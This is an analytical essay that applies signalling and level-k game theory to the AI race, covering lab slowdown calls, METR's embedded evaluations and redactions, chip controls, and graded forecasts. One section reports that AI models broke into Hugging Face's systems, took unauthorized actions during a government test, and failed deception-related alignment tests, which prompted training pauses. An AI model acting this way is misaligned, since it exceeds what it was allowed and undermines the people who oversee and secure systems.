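A fully strategic rival could not conclude from the essay alone that Amodei was sincere. If it started with even odds and thought that an insincere Anthropic would have published the same essay, it would still give even odds after reading it. If it thought that an insincere Anthropic would have been only half as likely to publish as a sincere one, it would raise its estimate that Anthropic was sincere to 67%. The endorsements add little, because Altman and Musk gave up little by agreeing in public, too.

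The same arithmetic limits what Palihapitiya can infer. Anthropic would probably gain from rules that burden open-source competitors, which is a good reason to discount what it says. But a lab can believe in a proposal that benefits it, so a reader who concludes that Anthropic spoke because it would gain is treating an uninformative message as evidence of bad faith.

Sacks was right that no law stopped a lab from slowing down. Anthropic didn't slow down on its own, so it didn't want to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. But it might still join a mutual pause, since a lab in a stag hunt also races as long as it expects the others to race.

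The Chinese reading is better supported, because Amodei's proposals included measures that would hurt China whether or not anyone slowed down. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, notes that Amodei urged tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that companies that are ahead want everyone to slow down when their lead gets harder to keep.

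Ma was asking what an offer reveals about the player who makes it, a step that many people miss. Crawford describes an experiment by Isabelle Brocas and colleagues in which two players each chose whether to bet or to pass and keep 10. The bet went ahead only if both chose it, and its payoffs depended on which of three equally likely states was true:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
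| **Player 1** | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| **Player 2** | 0 | 30 | 5 |

The state was A, B or C. Player 1 knew only whether it was C, and player 2 knew only whether it was A. If player 1 learned that it was not C, the bet looked worth 15 on average. But player 2 would refuse in A, so the bet could go ahead only in B, where player 1 would get 5. Player 2 could infer that player 1 would accept only in C, where player 2 would get 5. So no bet should go ahead, but half of the players chose to bet.

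Unlike this bet, a slowdown can benefit both sides. Suspicion about the terms is reasonable, but Ma went further and predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma was claiming that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, which nothing in the offer establishes. A lab that sincerely feared both an accident and China racing ahead during a pause might have asked for the same chip controls. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

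A fully strategic reader's suspicion should depend on what the sender proposes. If Amodei had offered to ease chip controls in return for a verified Chinese slowdown, a strategic reader would have found the containment theory less convincing. A reader who would still have called the offer containment is applying a fixed discount, like the rival in the table above who always subtracts two points.

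It is hard to tell which kind of reader the Chinese government is. The Global Times article was itself a message to foreigners, and its experts may have said what was expected of them. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering" and called for joint development of AI for good, but in the remarks Qi reported, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

### Outside evaluators as a signal

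Letting evaluators in is more convincing than publishing an essay because the evaluators may find something embarrassing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

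OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The promise was a smaller step for Anthropic than it appeared, because the company already had some idea of what close inspection would involve. METR staff had started work there on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

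Anthropic still faced two findings that a lab seeking only good publicity would not have welcomed. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The news reached the public under headlines like Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

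#### What the redactions do to the signal

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it notes.

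In the example above, only careful labs invited inspectors, because exposure would lower a careless lab's payoff by 8. If a careless lab could redact enough to halve that loss, its total loss from inspection would be 4 + 4 = 8, less than the 10 it gains from seeming careful. It would then invite inspectors too, and rivals could no longer tell from an invitation whether a lab was careful.

METR's terms partly prevent this. Anthropic could not stop it from stating its main conclusions about risk, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A suspicious reader can count a redaction against the lab, which restores some of the penalty for hiding things. The disclosure experiments suggest that many readers won't be suspicious enough, but they will probably be more suspicious if they are told that evidence is missing than if they have to notice it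 themselves.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason, but rival labs are among the main audiences for evidence about how Anthropic behaves, and the evidence most likely to convince them may also help them go faster. Since they can't see what was redacted, they have to trust METR's judgment.

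*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to deserve that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of the company's models. These ties matter less if METR publishes findings that Anthropic dislikes, as it did in November. But a Chinese lab has little reason to rely on a Californian nonprofit's assurances about an American competitor.

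Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. That weakens METR's authority, but rivals would see the evaluators being expelled and could treat it as bad news even if they learned nothing else. It is more dangerous for a lab to narrow access gradually, by redacting more of each report or delaying it longer, because readers are less likely to notice.

Even from a perfectly credible report, rivals would learn only about what the evaluators were asked to examine. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed mostly covers the period before the September call, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterward. METR put the figure at 2 but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A rival that already expects Anthropic to race could take the high end as confirmation and speed up, while one that hopes for a pause could point to the low end.

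## What AI labs and governments have done, and how forecasts fared

The best evidence of what players expected from their rivals is what they wrote or said before they knew the outcome. OpenAI's early years are unusually well documented because Elon Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts made many of the founders' emails public.

### Starting a lab to beat Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in the online collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman took Google's progress as given and looked for the best response, as a level-1 player would. In the collection's emails from the next 16 months, nobody asks whether a new lab would make Google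 go faster.

The founders thought further ahead about hiring. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff and proposed raising their pay before the offers arrived. The company gave the founding team another $100,000 a year and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers. The same people thus anticipated a rival's response in one decision but not in another, much as players in experiments reason to different depths in different games.

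In February 2016, Musk wrote that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Someone may follow this rule because they think underestimating a rival is the worse mistake, even though they look like a shallow reasoner who assumes every rival is moving at full speed. If speeds are strategic complements and every lab follows the rule, they will all race faster than an accurate view of their rivals would justify. Musk also thought that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Given that enmity, he might have backed OpenAI even if he had expected Google to speed up in response.

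Musk's later testimony is weaker evidence, because he was describing events from a decade earlier while suing OpenAI, and the jury found for the company. In April 2026, he told the court that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also traced OpenAI's founding to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (Fortune, 2026).

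Musk overestimated Google. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that OpenAI could hope to compete with Google only by joining his car company, Tesla, and that its chances would be small even then. OpenAI stayed independent of Tesla and was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### Google's reply to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. Google already had a similar chatbot but had not released it to the public. In December, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. By January, Google was planning to speed up its reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023.

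Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Nadella had expected Google to react and welcomed it, since Google had far more search revenue to lose. A company that starts a race may therefore have anticipated its rival's response and even meant to provoke it.

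It is harder to tell what Google expected. Its managers may have assumed that nobody else would release a chatbot so soon, or they may have foreseen a rival's release and still thought waiting was worth the risk. Dean's remark fits both explanations.

### Why executives keep building data centers

In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that underinvesting in AI was a much greater risk than overinvesting. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that many companies might well be overbuilding, but that each was making a rational decision because falling behind would do it so much harm.

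The shipowners described earlier seemed partly to forget that their competitors were ordering ships too. Zuckerberg described overbuilding across the whole industry and planned to build anyway. His argument holds if falling behind is costly enough. For example, if an unneeded data center wastes $200 billion but lacking a needed one costs $1 trillion, a company should build whenever the chance of needing it is above one in six. Both men were defending spending they had already chosen, so they may have had other reasons that they didn't state.

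### Chip controls and China's replies

In September 2022, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States wanted as large a lead as possible. The next month, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron and began to require licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, a day after the US government tightened its chip controls.

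China's 2025 limits on rare earth exports were a response to American tariffs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They are therefore weaker evidence of how China responds to chip controls.

American officials have also tried to predict how China would respond if allowed to buy chips. In July 2025, when Washington decided to let Nvidia resume selling China a weaker chip, the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Lutnick had either overlooked how China would react to his explanation or cared more about his American audience.

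By November 2026, China could buy a better Nvidia chip, the H200, but was ordering few. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was because China was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought it was "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That effort could be a response to the controls, but China had wanted to make its own chips long before 2022.

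Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping the evasion of export controls and the copying of American models through distillation. This would work only if China found no other way to catch up in the meantime.

### The training pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had its own incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

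Both pauses covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where it tests models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. That reason does not depend on what OpenAI might do. Anthropic also disclosed the pause only after most of the training had resumed, so it probably did not pause in the hope that OpenAI would follow.

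Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but the same accidents could have prompted both. Anthropic might also have copied OpenAI, unless its managers decided to pause before they knew about OpenAI's pause.

These pauses show that a lab can stop part of its training for a few weeks without a promise from its rivals, but they are much weaker evidence about a long halt. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave, and a short, partial pause suits both aims.

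In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It may have delayed because it thought the model was dangerous or because it expected customers to dislike a deceptive model, and neither reason involves a forecast about competitors. It may also have forecast that a month would not matter because its rivals were not far enough ahead.

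### Trump and Xi

In September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". His first remark is a forecast that treats China's pace as fixed, while the second is about payoffs. A government that cared only about staying ahead could still accept a mutual pause that preserved its lead if it trusted China to comply, though China would have less reason to agree.

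Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. According to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons two years earlier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the AI race.

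He was probably right, so the agreement is weak evidence that either country would slow down. Each government has reasons to keep control of its weapons whatever the other does. The incident channel could matter more, because a government that learns about its rival's accidents has less need to guess why the rival has paused.

### What three forecasts assumed about rivals

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, predicted that China would be slow to realize how much AI mattered, but would then try hard to steal American secrets and outbuild the United States. It also predicted that the American government would start its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner hoped that a clear American lead would then convince China that it couldn't win and persuade it to accept a deal.

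*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (March 2025), relies on states reasoning further ahead. It argues that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centers. A state that expects this holds back. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Deterrence fails if the leading state doesn't foresee the sabotage, or if its rivals can't detect or attack the project.

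*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese leaders realize that stealing one of OpenBrain's models would lead the company to tighten its security, so they debate whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. They wait, and steal its successor in February 2027. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has already secured its main data center.

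The American government in *AI 2027* shows less foresight. It tightens security too late to prevent the theft, and when China shows interest in an arms control treaty in August 2027, no treaty results. These details come from the authors' judgment, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises. Like the Intelligence Rising games, such exercises can suggest possible moves but can't establish how likely they are.

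### How the predictions about competition fared

The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions twice, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded Aschenbrenner's predictions. Its writer runs a website that tracks these predictions and used an AI model for much of the research and drafting, so there is reason for some caution about its grades.

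| Prediction | Made | Result | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI rises toward a trillion dollars | June 2024 | Ahead of forecast | Mid-2026 |
| Open-source models fade, leaving the US with a lasting advantage | June 2024 | Wrong, since they were 3 to 6 months behind | Mid-2026 |
| The US government starts an AI project by 2027 or 2028 | June 2024 | Undecided | Mid-2026 |
| The leading US company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | April 2025 | Wrong, since the lead was 0 to 2 months | February 2026 |
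| China's best company is about 6 months behind in mid-2026 | April 2025 | About right | August 2026 |
| China starts to bring its AI research under central control in mid-2026 | April 2025 | No sign of it | August 2026 |

*Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to grade because it recommends a policy more than it forecasts events. An absence of sabotage could mean that deterrence worked or that no state had considered sabotage.

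The verdict on open-source models depends on how "fading" is defined. A reader of the scorecard objected that these models are still far behind the best ones. For forecasting a race, it matters more that rivals could download a nearly equivalent model within months, because tightening a lab's security then delays them less.

The mistake about the American labs' lead also matters because a company nine months ahead could pause for a while and stay in front, while one ahead by two months or less could pause only briefly. Rivals that close are also more likely to treat one another's speeds as strategic complements. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, a company that slows down loses to its domestic competitors.

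*AI 2027* may also have been wrong about who would call for a slowdown. In its scenario, trailing American companies call for regulation to slow OpenBrain in July 2027, but OpenBrain has the president's support and carries on. In September 2026, Amodei, whose company was among the leaders, called for a slowdown.

### Separating errors about technology

A forecast can be right about how rivals will behave and wrong about the technology, or the reverse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. *AI 2027* was among the more accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. However, its forecast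 of the top AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 was too low, at $38 billion, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic.

The slower pace could explain why China had not centralized its research. *AI 2027* predicted this step for about 14 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of the predicted speed, it would come between about August and December 2026, so a grade given in August may have been premature. The slower pace does not explain the labs' closeness, because if all of them progressed more slowly, a given gap in ability would take more months to close.

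By April 2026, 27 of the 53 predictions in *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. A forecaster could reach such a total by being right about computers and revenue while misjudging how governments respond to each other, so an overall score can hide this difference in accuracy.

### Four explanations for one decision

Even the best records usually fit several explanations. If China does not centralize its AI research, a forecaster who sees only that outcome can't tell why. Its leaders may not have thought through what an American lead would mean, may care more about manufacturing, or may not know how good the best American models are. Domestic companies and officials may also be resisting central control.

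Data centers are an easier case because companies prepare forecasts before ordering one. The most useful record would be a lab's private estimate of how much its rivals would build. If the estimate was well below what those rivals had already announced, the lab neglected its competitors. If it matched their announcements but they later built more, the lab lacked information. If the estimate was accurate and the lab still built too much, the cause is more likely to be investor pressure or the lab's own aims, such as being first.

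An accurate estimate of how much rivals will build could still miss how they would respond to the lab's own order. Checking for this requires two estimates, one assuming that the lab goes ahead and one assuming that it doesn't. A lab that never made the second estimate skipped a step in its reasoning, like the managers in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*.

A Chinese halt that inspectors could verify would reveal the most about why the United States has refused to pause. If the United States then slowed down too, Bessent's stated reason would look genuine. If it kept racing, China's pace was not the obstacle, and the United States either wanted a larger lead or faced pressure at home. A change in American policy after an election, with no change in China, would point to domestic politics.

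It would also help to know whether American officials ever estimated how China would respond to an American pause. If they considered only what China was already doing, their reasoning was shallow even if their conclusion was right. If they made the estimate but couldn't tell whether China would comply, they lacked information, and better inspection might change their policy even if China's behavior stayed the same.

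### A procedure for forecasting

Since forecasters rarely have such evidence in time, they should check whether their conclusions depend on how deeply the players reason:

1. **State level 0.** Before looking at the outcome, describe what an unthinking rival would do and why. If there are two plausible answers, use both.
2. **Give a range of level shares.** Use at least one mostly shallow mixture and one deeper one, because the evidence can't settle on a single mixture.
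3. **Compare with equilibrium.** Calculate what fully strategic players with the same payoffs would do.
4. **Report which conclusions change.** Separate those that hold in every version from those that depend on level 0, the mixture or the payoffs.

A government can use the earlier two-lab speed example to estimate how fast labs will race and how much a new rule would slow them. With complements, each lab's best speed is 20 plus 0.6 times its rival's speed, and with substitutes it is 80 minus 0.6 times that speed. The rule lowers the constant by 10 in both cases.

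An unthinking lab might keep last year's pace, say 40, or go flat out at 100, as Musk and Bessent assumed of their rivals. In the shallow mixture, 60% of labs are at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. In the deeper one, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The level-k model gives these average results:

| | Equilibrium | Shallow mixture | Deeper mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed with complements, level 0 at 40** | 50 | 45 | 46 |
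| **Speed with complements, level 0 at 100** | 50 | 74 | 68 |
| **Speed with substitutes, level 0 at 40** | 50 | 53 | 51 |
| **Speed with substitutes, level 0 at 100** | 50 | 36 | 47 |
| **Slowdown from the rule, complements** | 25 | 13 | 16 |
| **Slowdown from the rule, substitutes** | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The forecaster can't tell the government whether the race will be faster than in equilibrium, because that depends on level 0 and on whether speeds are complements or substitutes. The rule slows the race in every version, but by varying amounts. With complements, an equilibrium forecast predicts a slowdown of 25, but labs that reason only a few steps ahead would slow by 13 to 16, because they don't fully allow for their rivals slowing down as well.

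These slowdowns follow from assuming that labs expect an unthinking rival to ignore the rule. With substitutes, a level-1 lab that expected the rule to slow such a rival by more than about 17 would speed up instead. The forecaster should report this exception too, and could test it before the rule takes effect by asking labs how much they expect it to slow their competitors.
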